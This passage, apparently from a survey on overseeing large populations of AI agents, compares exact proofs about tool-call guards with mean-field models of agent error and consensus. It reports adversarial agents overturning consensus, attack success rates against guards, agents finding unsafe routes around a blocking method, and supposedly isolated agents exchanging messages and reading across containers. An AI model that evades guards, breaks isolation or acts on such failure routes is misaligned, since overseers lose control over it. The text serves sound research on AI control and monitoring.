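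A model update can change every rate in a fluid model, so the analyst has to measure the rates again. The proof about tool calls remains valid because it doesn't use those rates. But it does depend on descriptions of the tools, which need another review after each tool update. Sankar and colleagues reviewed 199 of these descriptions by hand for one benchmark.

The share of adversarial agents needed to overturn a consensus depends on the contact network and on where those agents sit in it. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the fitted naming-game agents of the previous section on networks of up to 100,000 agents. They also tested how many committed agents it took to overturn a word that a population of 10,000 had already agreed on. On the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the median share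 needed was 3% if the committed agents occupied the best-connected positions, 16% if they occupied random ones and 35% if they occupied the least-connected ones. For most models, networked populations were easier to overturn than populations in which everyone meets everyone. The basic mean-field equation, which assumes that everyone meets everyone, would therefore tend to overestimate a networked population's robustness.

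The network rarely changed which word won, but when it did, a larger population made the error more certain. For GPT-4o choosing between "tall" and "short", "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs when any two agents could meet, while "short" won at least 94.5% when each agent had four fixed contacts.

A fluid model can be more accurate when agents' contacts change. As a control, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all connections before every interaction, which removes the correlations between neighbours and preserves only each agent's number of contacts. An analyst could describe such a population with one class of agents for each number of contacts. Fixed or adversarially chosen contacts are harder to model than contacts that change rapidly at random.

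The assumed pattern of contacts is sometimes false. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. A fluid model or an exact proof that assumed isolation would have been wrong there. Such assumptions need testing on the real system. Wu and colleagues tested one widely used setup for running coding agents in separate containers and found that one container could read data from another over a default network. Another setup, which gave each run its own network, blocked the transfer.

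### Arguments for each side and the replies

The argument for exact proofs is that failures rare for one agent happen daily in a large population, and that an adversary looks for the worst run, not a typical one. Sankar and colleagues provide some evidence from a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Without the guard, five Qwen models made at least 33 tool calls that the Lean policy forbids. With the guard, none of these calls went through.

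One objection is that a proof is only as good as the policy it enforces. Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge whether agents broke the original English policy. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the guard and 6.5% with the version of the guard that explains its refusals. Some of these flags may be mistakes, but the Lean policy covers only the parts of the English policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and named specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated only 25–34% of English descriptions correctly into a formal planning language. Human review, as in the Lean policies, should reduce such errors, but the proofs do not establish that the reviewers understood the English correctly.

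Proofs can also make agents less useful. On a second benchmark, which tests attacks on agents, the guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of that loss comes from a strict policy rather than the proof, because the guard in that test let agents read data but not change it. On the customer-service benchmark, task success fell only from 72.7% to 70.9%. Dantas and colleagues report a study of another method that blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks were both safe and correct, because agents found other unsafe routes. They stress that this finding rests on a single study.

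Another objection is that permitted actions can add up to harm in a large population. If 30,000 agents are each allowed to send ten messages a day to the same office, it can receive 300,000 a day without any single message breaking a rule. A central counter can address this by turning a limit on the total into an exact rule. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, so the guard must refuse a payment of 70. But the agents share the counter, so they have to queue if many need it at once.

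Distribution-level guarantees are useful for failures that nobody can rule out. No one can prove that an AI agent will never write a faulty line of code, but an operator can measure how often it does and predict how many faults will reach customers. The fluid equation takes very little computation to solve, so the operator can also compare thousands of staffing levels or review policies.

An average can hide who is harmed. If 0.1% of requests fail, all of the failures might fall on one customer. An analyst can put that customer's agents in their own class, but only after thinking of the problem. The explicit error bounds are also often too loose to use, but if the model's rates are known, the analyst can simulate the real population size instead. Neither remedy helps against an adversary who changes the rates after the analyst has measured them.

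### Dividing the work

These arguments suggest using each method where its assumptions are easiest to meet:

| Question | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May an agent make this call? Can two agents hold the same lock? | Exact proof about the guard or the lock | One violation can matter, and the proof needs no model of the agents |
| How many agents are waiting, failing or following a bad plan? | Fluid model, with simulation for small populations or rare events | The answer is an amount, and it depends on rates |
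| Do the fitted rates still describe the live agents? | Statistical checks on fresh data | Updates, new tasks and adversaries change the rates |

This division is a proposal, not an established practice, although each part has precedents. The parts also depend on each other. If a guard denies 2% of calls and each denied agent tries again, the proof covers the denials, and a fluid model can predict the extra load from the retries. A proof that an agent cannot reach some state also lets the analyst leave that state out of the fluid model. If agents can reach that state by a route that bypasses the guard, both results fail, so the operator has to test for such routes separately.

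For the statistical check, an operator could compare the model's predictions with the behaviour of a random sample of live agents after each update. If the model predicts that 5% of tasks fail, it expects about 50 failures in 1,000 independent tasks, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 80 failures would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Tasks that share a prompt or a tool are not independent, so the sample should include many different prompts and tools. The check covers only conditions that occur in the sample, which may not include a deliberate attack.

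Some existing work combines two of the three parts. Bortolussi's hybrid models join discrete and continuous components, but they yield probabilities, not proofs that hold for every N. Flint and colleagues fitted agents to language models, compared the fitted agents with live ones, then used a mean-field equation. Sankar and colleagues combine a proof about permissions with measurements of how often agents succeed. No published system appears to join all three parts for a large population of AI agents. Dantas and colleagues found no single approach that is sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and able to preserve usefulness.

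The most direct use of mean-field equations for checking AI agents' work is a model from November 2026. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, consider agents that pass work along a chain. An agent introduces a new error with probability g. If the work it receives already contains an error, a check catches it with probability ρ. The fraction m of faulty work then follows

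$$m_{t+1}=g+(1-g)(1-\rho)\,m_t,$$

which settles at g/(g + ρ − gρ). With g = 5% and ρ = 80%, 6.2% of the work is faulty in the long run. Without any checks, all of it eventually is. Even perfect checks leave 5%, because in this model they catch only errors from earlier stages.

Anand and Singh also prove a bound for finite populations. With these values and 30,000 agents in each role, the expected gap between the actual fraction and the equation's solution is at most 0.36 percentage points at any time, if both start at the same value. The bound requires agents to err independently given the state of their tools, and Anand and Singh state that shared model errors can invalidate it.

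The condition of the tools affects the faulty fraction more than the finite size of the population does. Anand and Singh's model includes a testing tool that all agents share and that can degrade without anyone noticing. If this reduces ρ from 80% to 20% for long enough, the faulty fraction rises from 6.2% to 20.8%, regardless of the number of agents. The operator in their model infers the tool's condition from a noisy signal and switches to a more expensive independent check when degradation seems likely. In six simulated scenarios with equal spending, this reduced expected losses in some cases and made no difference in others. Their only test with a real language model used nine prompts and did not include a degraded tool or multiple agents working together.
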